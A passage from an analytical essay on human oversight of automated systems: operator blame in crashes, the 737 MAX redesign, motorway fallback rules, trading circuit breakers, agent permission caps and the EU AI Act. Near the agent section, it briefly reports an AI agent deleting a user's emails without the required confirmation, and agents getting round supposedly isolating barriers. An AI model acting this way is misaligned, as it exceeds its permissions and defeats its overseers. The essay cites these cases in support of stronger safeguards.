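| Wrong decisions the reviewers recognise | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| Decisions the reviewers overturn | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 2 | 120 | 120 |

An independent check of the decisions that reviewers accepted would identify the first office, because almost all of its accepted decisions would be right. The check would not distinguish between the other two, which leave the same number of errors, so somebody would also have to find out what the reviewers thought. An office could ask reviewers to record their own judgement of each case separately from the official decision, and count the overrides they tried to make but could not complete or that a supervisor refused. The passive reviewers need help finding errors, but training the powerless ones to be more alert would achieve little because they have already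 found most of the errors.

The time spent on each case is useful mainly when it is too short for a proper review, such as an average of 1.2 seconds. Ten minutes does not prove that a proper review took place. It would help more to know which documents the reviewer opened, and whether they contained anything that could have exposed the error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*) used a model to examine 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents and found that 72 per cent contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred. An attentive supervisor with access to the record could have noticed that evidence, but might have had no warning in the other runs.

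Of the records described here, only Anthropic's test with dangerous commands comes close to distinguishing a good system from a passive reviewer, because the experimenters knew which command was wrong. The testers could all refuse it, so they were not powerless. In Poland, the reasons Kuziemski and Misuraca give suggest a mix of passivity and powerlessness, since a clerk who believes the program is objective is passive, while one who fears a supervisor is closer to powerless. We don't know how often the program was wrong, so we cannot rule out that most of its decisions deserved to stand.

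Checking accepted decisions takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If one accepted decision in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors. An organisation that relies on reviewers to catch rare but serious errors would therefore have to check a very large sample, or concentrate on the kinds of cases where an error would do the most harm.

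## How blame falls on operators

Journalists and the public usually start blaming someone for an accident long before investigators have worked out what the operator could have done. They learn that a person had a working control and did not use it or used it badly. Case histories, experiments and court records give some idea of when this leads people to blame an operator unfairly.

### The moral crumple zone

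Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, its operator can end up bearing the moral and legal responsibility while the technology keeps its reputation for being sound. This can happen whether or not anyone intends it. The title compares operators to the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the people inside, except that operators protect the system rather than its users.

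The idea builds on research by Elish and Tim Hwang into the history of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots. Automation gradually took over much of the work of flying an airliner, but US regulations kept the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over it. Courts have consistently upheld that rule. Certification has a similar effect, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then cannot work out what is happening, no certified part has malfunctioned, so only the pilot can be found at fault.

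One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. One pilot wrongly pulled the nose up. The angle became so extreme that the computers rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

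French investigators described failures of equipment, feedback and training as well as the crew's mistakes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. They gave less attention to the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish accepts that the pilots should initially have had enough knowledge and time to recover. The crash is therefore a better example of one-sided blame than of blaming people who lacked effective control.

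In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The operators could not directly measure the water level in a crucial tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Within two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but still concluded that the accident would have been minor without human failures. That conclusion is accurate but incomplete, because the operators were acting on misleading readings when they made the accident worse.

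Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. Operators seem more likely to be blamed when an accident gets immediate publicity and they visibly did something wrong. After the Uber crash in Tempe, the police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault. Federal investigators had not yet published anything about Uber's software.

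Elish chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, so they aren't evidence of how common it is. They also concern public opinion more than law, although Elish expects public opinion to influence how courts and regulators treat new technology.

### Experiments on blame

In an online experiment published in 2022, researchers tested whether people take a driver's ability into account when they assign blame. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and gave each of them one of five stories about a partially automated car. In every story, the car drove itself successfully for a long time and then asked the driver to take over in an urgent situation. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. The driver had been:

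- paying attention
- using the car's entertainment system for a few seconds
- using it for several minutes
- daydreaming for a few seconds
- daydreaming for several minutes

Participants rated how aware the driver would be of the situation and whether the driver could take control successfully. They then rated how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were for the crash. All ratings were out of 100.

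The driver's responsibility rating was about 65 points higher than the car's and 56 points higher than the manufacturer's. Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points less aware than attentive ones, and they thought less aware drivers were less able to take control. Yet they blamed less able drivers about as much as more able ones. The best estimate is that a driver rated ten points less able received only 0.7 points less blame, and the upper end of the 99 per cent confidence interval is a reduction of 2.3 points.

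Participants gave distracted drivers about ten points more blame than attentive ones, and blamed drivers who daydreamed about as much as those who used the entertainment system. The extra blame is reasonable for drivers who used the entertainment system, because they gave up some ability voluntarily. It is harder to justify for daydreamers, whose minds wandered during a monotonous task. The participants' ratings conflict with Flemisch's rule that responsibility should not exceed ability, unless drivers could have been expected to prevent their daydreaming.

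Most participants who explained their ratings argued that the driver had chosen to use the car and had a duty to supervise it as the manual required. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, blamed the driver less. The researchers did not tell participants how automation affects attention, so we don't know whether knowing this would have changed their minds. Experience with partially automated cars might also change their minds, since 201 of the 250 had never or rarely driven one. Participants may also have thought the car did what it should because it asked the driver to take over. They might have judged a failure without a warning differently.

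*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) compared cars that divide the driving differently. Participants in the United States read about a car that stayed on course and killed a pedestrian when it should have swerved. In cars with two drivers, one human and one automated, the second driver was supposed to correct the first but did nothing. The ratings, again out of 100, combine blame with causal responsibility.

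| Who was driving | Person in the car | Car or its manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76 | 36 |
| Person, with the car as backup | 73 | 49 |
| Car, with the person as backup | 70 | 60 |
| Car alone | 33 | 76 |

The third row describes cars with a supervising driver. Adding that driver to a fully autonomous car lowered the rating of the car or its manufacturer by 16 points, although the car made the same mistake. In another of Awad and colleagues' experiments, a machine that drove into a pedestrian received about 68 points when a second machine was supposed to correct it and 57 when a human was. These results are good evidence for one part of Elish's argument, that a human supervisor draws blame away from the technology. They don't show that people blame operators who had no chance to intervene, because the stories treated the person's inaction as a mistake.

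The gap between the driver and the manufacturer was also much smaller here than in the experiment on distraction, at about 11 points rather than 56. The stories may explain this, because the car made a clear driving error here, while in the distraction experiment it asked for help and most of the drivers were distracted.

Awad and colleagues also described cars that were driving themselves correctly until the person took over and steered into a pedestrian. The person received 83 to 87 points, compared with 70 to 73 for failing to correct the car's mistake. An operator who mainly wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason not to override a system they doubt.

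### When people blame the machine

The same experiments suggest that people do not always spare the technology from blame. When the automation wrongly took over from a person who was driving correctly, participants blamed it about as much as they blamed people who made the equivalent mistake. Awad and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people may blame robots more than humans for the same decision, and lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same error.

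Blame also moves to the manufacturer when the person in the car cannot override it. Participants gave the occupant of a fully autonomous car 33 points, less than half of what they gave the supervising driver. They still assigned the occupant some blame, perhaps because they thought that anyone who gets into such a car accepts some of the risk.

The results suggest that people judge operators mainly by their formal control. They blame the occupant much less when a car has no steering wheel, because the occupant obviously could not have steered. When the car has a wheel that is nearly impossible to use in time, they seem to blame the driver only slightly less. A manufacturer that keeps an ineffective override may therefore protect its own reputation while the driver takes the blame, even if it kept the override for good reasons.

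### Doctors and ambulance crews

Doctors who use AI could face the same problem. In 2024 Tom Lawton and colleagues warned that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks", who absorb legal responsibility for an AI system's errors as a heat sink absorbs heat. A doctor who accepts a harmful recommendation may have to answer for it in court, even if they had no practical way to check how the system reached it.

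A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave some support to this concern. Mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had spotted the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. It did not significantly help the radiologist if the AI had missed the abnormality too. Some additional blame may be fair, however, because a radiologist who could have looked again at an area marked by the AI had more opportunity to catch the error. How much blame is fair depends on how often the AI marks healthy tissue.

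People who might be blamed themselves also blame operators. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about a future self-driving ambulance that would not need anyone to use the wheel or pedals. Asked who would be most responsible for a crash on a non-emergency trip, 21 chose the crew on board, eight the driving system or its manufacturer, and five the fire department. The answers for emergency driving were similar. The 18 respondents who chose the crew in both situations assigned the crew about 85 per cent of the responsibility.

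This is surprising, because the crew might be treating a patient at the time. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi suggest that respondents were thinking of professional duties as well as physical control. People may accept responsibility as part of a job without believing they could have prevented a particular crash. The survey was small and limited to one station, and almost none of the respondents had ridden in a highly automated vehicle. One wrote that the prospect of drivers having to answer for crashes during automated driving would put them off using it.

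### The Tempe prosecution

Only the operator was convicted over Elaine Herzberg's death. In 2019 prosecutors announced they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The following year, a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Because of the plea, no criminal jury weighed the operator's conduct against Uber's design and staffing decisions. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no civil jury did either.

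It was fair to hold the operator responsible, since an attentive one could probably have prevented the death. It is much less clear that she should have been the only person to face criminal charges. Elish's idea applies here, because even a deserved punishment can distract attention from other people's decisions. Criminal law makes this more likely, because it is easier to prove that one person was watching a television show than to prove that a particular manager was criminally negligent in organising the work.

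### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A civil jury in Florida compared a driver's blame for a crash with the manufacturer's. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot would have limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator, which took it to 62 mph (100 km/h). He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

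The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what each side knew and disputed before the trial, and much of it counted against McGee. He agreed that if he had been looking, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He knew that the car would not stop at stop signs and that he was responsible for supervising it. An alert 66 seconds before the crash had also warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator.

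Other evidence counted against Tesla. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the collision and displayed a visual alert, which was of little use because the driver was reaching for the floor. The owner's manual described automatic steering as intended only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use it on country roads like this one.

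The system had also locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months. He often got round this by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

McGee believed Autopilot would stop for a parked car. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged such beliefs. They cited a promotional video containing the line "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons," though there was no evidence that McGee had seen it.

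In August 2025 the jury found the driver, McGee, 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The Express Tribune (2025) reports that the jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee owed nothing under the judgment because he was not a defendant. According to Fortune, he had settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides family.

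In February 2026, the judge refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation (Electrek). That limit would be about $128 million. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

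The main argument for Tesla appears in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other business groups. The plaintiffs had said the car lacked three safeguards: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The brief argues that these were not standard in 2019, that ordinary buyers would not have expected them, and that no car that existed then would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car stop for no reason and get hit from behind.

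These are serious objections to the legal finding, which depends on what was reasonable when Tesla built the car, but they matter less to the moral question of whether Tesla could have done more. The objection about false braking does not apply to blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads, and Tesla already had records of McGee's repeated inattention.

The verdict is evidence that operators don't always absorb all the blame. It also fits one result of the distraction experiment, in which participants who pointed to faults in the car's design blamed the manufacturer more and the driver less. The jurors had heard a great deal about the design. But one verdict doesn't show that other juries would decide the same way.

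It also matters that the victims were bystanders. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). In most US states, a driver who sued would receive nothing if the jury divided the fault as it did here, with one-third assigned to the manufacturer.

### Testing whether blame is fair

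The usual argument for blaming the driver is that they knew they had to supervise the car and chose to switch on the automation anyway. This is convincing only if the driver understood the duty and was free to refuse it. A careful person must also have been able to carry out the duty, unless the driver had good reason to think they could not. Someone who accepts a task without knowing it is impossible has made a mistake, but is not necessarily to blame for it.

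McGee's case meets these conditions fairly well. He knew his duty, could have driven without Autopilot, and had 23 reminders that he was not paying enough attention. Even if Autopilot had made it harder for him to concentrate, he could have stopped using it. We can therefore blame him for his earlier decision to use it, as we would blame a drunk driver.

The opposing argument is that automation erodes an ability drivers still need when they use it. This excuses a driver only if the effect is strong enough to impair a careful person, it contributed to the crash, and the driver did not cause the problem by a further choice, such as picking up a phone. The argument is weaker in McGee's case. One of the plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. Another expert thought McGee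 had relied on the car to cover for him, but conceded that he might have been distracted anyway.

The argument is much stronger for the drivers in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it. More than a quarter of the drivers crashed in the same situation, so a crash is poor evidence that a particular driver was unusually careless. But most drivers avoided the obstacle, so the crashes don't show that those who hit it had no effective control.

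A driver whose mind wanders falls between these cases. They may know that they must pay attention but not that supervising a reliable machine makes this harder, and they may not notice their attention slipping. Manufacturers have less excuse for not knowing. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers restrict these systems to suitable conditions and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. According to the Florida court's order, Tesla did not respond. If we blame drivers because they should have foreseen that the automation might fail, we should also blame manufacturers who could foresee that drivers would stop watching it.

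Blaming the driver does not require us to excuse the manufacturer. Participants in Awad and colleagues' experiment gave the supervising driver 70 points and the car or its manufacturer 60, which add up to more than 100. A jury that must divide fault into percentages has to take every point it adds to the driver's share from someone else's. The percentages are useful for deciding who pays, but a 67 per cent share for the driver does not mean that the manufacturer's conduct was only half as bad.

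The argument from choice is weakest for people who use automation because their employer tells them to. Devitt (2022), writing about military AI, argues that people are blameworthy only if they understand their situation, can intervene and have real autonomy over the decision. She warns that armed forces may put conscientious people in positions where they cannot meet these conditions, and that society is likely to punish them when civilians die. A motorist can switch Autopilot off and drive manually, but a soldier, a hospital doctor or an ambulance driver may have to refuse an order or leave the job to avoid supervising a machine. Their agreement to supervise it is therefore much weaker evidence that they accepted the blame for its errors.

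## Design remedies

Some design remedies make it easier for the operator to override the machine by providing more time, clearer information or a better control. Others make a last-moment override unnecessary by limiting what the machine can do or having it reach safety without the operator's help. Regulators tried both approaches on the Boeing 737 MAX. After the Lion Air crash, they relied on pilots to override the software, and after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, they required Boeing to change the software.

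### Strengthening the operator's override

The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), reports that after the Lion Air crash it concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could diagnose and handle it using existing procedures, because another crew had landed the same aircraft safely the night before. That one success was weak evidence about an average crew, since the earlier crew had a third pilot to help. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised version of the runaway stabiliser procedure as an interim measure. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew found that procedure quickly but still crashed.

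Before the 737 MAX flew passengers again, Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures, and pilots had to complete special training. Boeing also repaired an alert that tells pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. The alert had worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator.

More information can also overload a crew. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor eventually leads crews to the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Simulator sessions run by the European regulator confirmed that this procedure gave them too much to do, according to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). The revised procedure lets crews pull a circuit breaker to stop the control column shaking. In Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), a company pilot still describes the checklist for an angle-of-attack problem as "extensive".

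US law will require every 737 MAX to have a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents (FAA, 2025). According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), airlines have until October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash, to update existing aircraft. A silencing switch would have helped the Qantas crew, but it also lets a pilot silence a true warning.

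*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen rules of thumb for helping people and machines work together. One is to show data in context. For example, a marathon runner's low resting heart rate may keep setting off a hospital alarm, but staff who can see the patient's usual rate will know the threshold is wrong for that person. Designers and human factors specialists tried the rules on real products and gave feedback on the rules. This tests whether designers can apply the rules, but not whether the resulting designs prevent errors.

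Shared steering and better warnings can speed up a driver's response, and planted errors may keep a reviewer alert. In experiments, explanations did little to help reviewers. None of these measures helps when there is no time to respond.

### Limiting the machine's authority

After the second crash, the FAA set a stricter aim that safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure if the stabiliser system fails in any foreseeable way. Boeing therefore restricted MCAS, the software that had pushed the nose down.

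| Before | After |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor | The computers compare two sensors, and switch MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
| MCAS could start again five seconds after pilots released the trim switches | MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high |
| Repeated activations could move the stabiliser too far for pilots to counter with the control column | MCAS switches off while pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone |

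One activation can now move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees. At the system's rate of 0.27 degrees per second, that takes about nine seconds, as long as the first nose-down movement on the Ethiopian flight. The new software would have blocked the two movements that followed. Under the last limit in the table, pilots can also keep the aircraft level just by pulling back on the column, which they do by instinct.

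A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, so the computers switch MCAS off. This is acceptable only because a 737 MAX remains stable and can land safely after losing MCAS, as EASA's flight tests confirmed.

The comparison would not detect an error if both sensors were wrong by a similar amount. If the computers detect an electrical failure in one sensor, MCAS keeps using the other. The FAA considers a second failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and the limit of one activation would still apply. Having several limits is sensible because any one of them may have a gap. For example, the Qantas aircraft compared three sensors, and false data still got through.

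Limits on a program also don't protect against a fault that bypasses the program. EASA found that damage to a single bundle of wires could have moved the stabiliser without any command from the computers, so Boeing had to separate the wires. Most of the evidence for the redesign comes from tests, including more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator testing that the FAA analysed. Tests like these are good at showing that a limit works against failures engineers have thought of.

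### Fallback states

Designers can give an automated car a fallback state, a safe condition that it reaches by itself when no human responds. This matters on a motorway, where a car cannot just switch off its automation and keep going.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* sets rules for cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the original version, in force from January 2021, covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules on changing lanes.

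When the car needs the driver, it issues a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request. It must make the warning stronger within four seconds. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the demand started. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

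| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in the ten seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Further distance needed to stop | 35 m | 163 m |
| Time from demand to standstill | 14 seconds | 19 seconds |

Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time in simulators, and matches the more cautious estimate of what a fully distracted driver needs. The more important difference from a Level 2 car is that if the driver is asleep or ill, the car stops instead of continuing with nobody in charge.

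The regulation also supports the driver's override. UNECE explains that as soon as the car issues a transition demand, it must switch off any of its displays that the driver was using for something other than driving. This doesn't affect handheld phones, and holding one slowed takeovers by more than a second in experiments.

This kind of fallback begins only if the car detects that it needs help. The car that steers towards the motorcyclist has detected nothing wrong, so it would neither issue a demand nor stop. The regulation reduces this risk by confining the system to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes, which rules out the country road in the example.

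Stopping can also create a new danger, and an airliner in flight cannot stop at all. A car stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle to the traffic behind it, which is one reason to let an automated car change lanes to reach the hard shoulder. Waymo's stalled robotaxis blocked fire engines during the San Francisco power cut.

Moving out of the way can be even worse than stopping. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over is usually a good response to a minor collision, but here the car should have stayed where it was. A machine often has to select a fallback when its information about its surroundings is least reliable, so designers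 should prefer one that remains safe if that information is wrong.

### Limits set in advance

Financial markets adopted automatic limits because computers trade too quickly for people to check each order. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. A joint report by the two US market regulators describes how a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its selling speed to trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs began passing the contracts rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster.

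At 2.45 pm, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. The pause interrupted the cycle of selling and gave buyers time to return, though it was too short for anyone to diagnose the problem. The pause did not apply to individual shares, some of which went on to trade for as little as one cent or as much as $100,000.

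US exchanges then introduced pauses for individual shares. Trades must now stay within a band around the recent price, and a share that stays at the edge of its band for fifteen seconds stops trading for five minutes. Turbulent trading on the morning of 24 August 2015 set off nearly 1,300 of these pauses, many of them in funds that hold other shares. Traders then found it harder to value the funds. A pause that calms one market can therefore add to the confusion when hundreds happen together.

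Other limits apply to a single firm. A US rule adopted in 2010 requires brokers to have automated checks that block orders above a preset financial limit before they reach an exchange. Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had no working check when its software sent out large numbers of unintended orders for 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, and it lost more than $460 million.

According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order against Knight, the firm had installed new code on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated an old program that no longer kept track of how much it had already traded, so it kept buying and selling. The software turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

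Knight's staff tried to correct the fault and made it worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old program there too. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight Capital had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. In 45 minutes, the firm built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of almost $2.5 million a second. An automatic check could have stopped the orders about a second after the fault began. Knight continued to lose money after the orders stopped because it still had to close those positions.

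### Permissions and caps for software agents

The same approach can contain a software agent that acts faster than its user can read. Suppose that a shop uses an agent to give refunds. The shop could set three kinds of limit:

- Permissions let the agent read orders and issue refunds, but not change a customer's bank details.
- Spending caps restrict it to £100 per refund and £2,000 a day.
- A 24-hour delay before any money leaves makes each refund reversible.

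If the agent malfunctions and issues a £100 refund every second, it reaches the daily cap in twenty seconds. No employee is likely to react that fast, but the shop can lose at most £2,000 that day, and staff have a day to cancel the payments. If only individual refunds were capped, the agent could issue £360,000 in refunds in an hour.

A reversible action gives the operator more time, but somebody still has to notice the error before that time runs out. Limits also don't prevent errors that fall within them, so an agent could repeatedly refund the wrong customers without exceeding a cap. Very tight limits create a different problem, since users who are constantly asked for exceptions will learn to approve them without looking.

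Organisations also need to enforce an agent's permissions outside the agent, because it may not follow instructions. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails had been told to ask first, but it was able to delete them without asking. An email account that blocked its deletion requests would have protected the messages. Technical barriers can fail too, as OpenAI found with its supposedly isolated agents, so organisations should check that the agent cannot get round them.

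In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that people may be unable to oversee systems of many interacting agents in real time. Such systems may also need guardrails that people put in place before deployment.

### Organising oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, so that the person watching the machine is not the only safeguard. In their hospital example, a radiologist in the real-time layer corrects an AI-generated report about one patient. In the systemic layer, a developer looks for patterns across many reports and may retrain the software. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties and can insist on retraining.

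An error that nobody could catch in time may be easy to see as part of a pattern. Tesla had records of George McGee's repeated lockouts from Autopilot before the Florida crash. No remote supervisor could have braked for him, but the company could have restricted his use of the system weeks earlier. The case also shows that monitoring for patterns fails if nobody has a duty to act on them.

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template for specifying who monitors what, who may intervene and how. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it showed that two people shared the job of overseer and each might leave it to the other. This is evidence that the template helps people find gaps on paper, but they did not measure whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

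Overseers also need work they can keep doing well. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months (*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, 2026). An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on how it should have behaved. The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and could not tell whether their comments made any difference.

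In the ninth week, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, message students and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using what the tutors had written. Tutors particularly valued the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing feature, which gave them a sense of community.

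Tutors still doubted that their work had an effect, because a single revision was not enough for them to connect their comments to the assistant's behaviour. They also still lacked a shared standard for a good answer. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard or help people discuss one, but somebody in charge has to decide what it is.

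The study was small, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. It recorded their experience of the work but not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. Its conclusion about standards is still convincing, because a reviewer who does not know what counts as an error cannot reliably correct one.

### Testing an override

A buyer or regulator can test whether an override works by causing a fault without warning and measuring what operators do. EASA did something similar when its pilots flew simulated failures of the 737 MAX. The results differed from the predictions in Boeing's documents, although EASA found no unsafe condition. EASA also decided that Boeing had not justified its assumption that pilots would recognise certain autopilot problems within half a second, and based the minimum height for using the autopilot on one second instead.

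Before the test begins, the tester should calculate how much time people will have to intervene and choose a pass mark. Participants should resemble the people who will do the job, and should use the system long enough to get used to it working. Each should face the fault only once, because people respond faster the second time. The tester also needs some runs in which nobody intervenes, to measure how often the fault causes harm, and some without a fault, to count unnecessary overrides.

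Suppose that a regulator tests the overtaking car on a closed track, with a soft dummy in place of the motorcyclist. The fault makes the car steer towards the dummy 4 seconds before impact. The car needs 1.2 seconds to get clear once the driver begins to brake or steer, so the driver must act within 2.8 seconds. With nobody intervening, the car hits the dummy every time. These are invented results for 60 drivers:

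| Stage | Drivers |
|---|---|
| Faced the fault | 60 |
| Noticed it before impact | 51 |
| Began to brake or steer before impact | 45 |
| Began within 2.8 seconds | 36 |
| Avoided the dummy | 33 |

The 45 drivers who responded took 2.4 seconds on average. A manufacturer could truthfully report that the average response was fast enough, but the override failed for 27 of the 60 drivers. The success rate was 55 per cent, and with a sample this size the true rate could plausibly be between about 42 and 67 per cent. If the regulator had required a success rate of at least 95 per cent, the car would clearly have failed. To be 95 per cent confident that a car met that standard, the regulator would need to see about 60 drivers in a row succeed.

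The remedy depends on the stage at which the override failed. Nine drivers never noticed the fault, so better monitoring of their attention might help. Six noticed it but did nothing, perhaps because they expected the car to correct itself, and they needed a clearer sign that it would not. Nine acted too late, and three acted in time but still hit the dummy. Automatic braking might have prevented some of these twelve collisions if its sensors did not share the fault.

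The result applies only to this fault at this distance, and to drivers who know they are in a study. Nearly all of the same drivers might succeed if they had eight seconds to respond but fail if they had two, so the regulator should repeat the test with different drivers at several distances. A reviewer's override needs the same kind of test, with a different time limit. For example, a bank could insert a fraudulent payment into the queue and measure whether a reviewer blocks it before the money leaves, with a safeguard to stop the payment if the reviewer does not.

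If drivers fail the test at four seconds, the manufacturer should not count them as a safeguard against faults that leave four seconds or less. It would have to make those faults very rare, add a safeguard that works without the driver, or prevent the car from overtaking on such roads.

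## Laws that require a person able to intervene

Laws on human oversight usually specify what a person must be able to do, but not how often the person must succeed. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed list of these abilities. The test in data protection law is whether a person took a real part in a decision. Governments are still debating how much control people must keep over autonomous weapons.

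### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as programs that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. It does not cover purely military systems. Cars and aircraft come mainly under separate safety rules, so the Act's oversight duties would not directly protect the motorcyclist in the overtaking example.

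Under the text that the European Commission publishes as *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The operator must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
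- intervene, or stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

These requirements go well beyond formal control. Understanding the system and its output gives operators what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and being able to override and stop it gives them causal power. The reference to a safe state also matters, because a stop button alone would not help a car in the middle of a swerve.

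The list does less to ensure that operators pay attention and have enough time to act. Being aware of automation bias does not prevent it, and warnings had mixed results in experiments. The article also doesn't specify how much time an operator needs to intervene. A regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system that acts too fast for them, but a provider could meet every item on the list with such a system.

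A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Separate checks are sensible because people who share a monitoring task tend to put in less effort. However, EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, border control, migration and asylum, where a false match can do serious harm.

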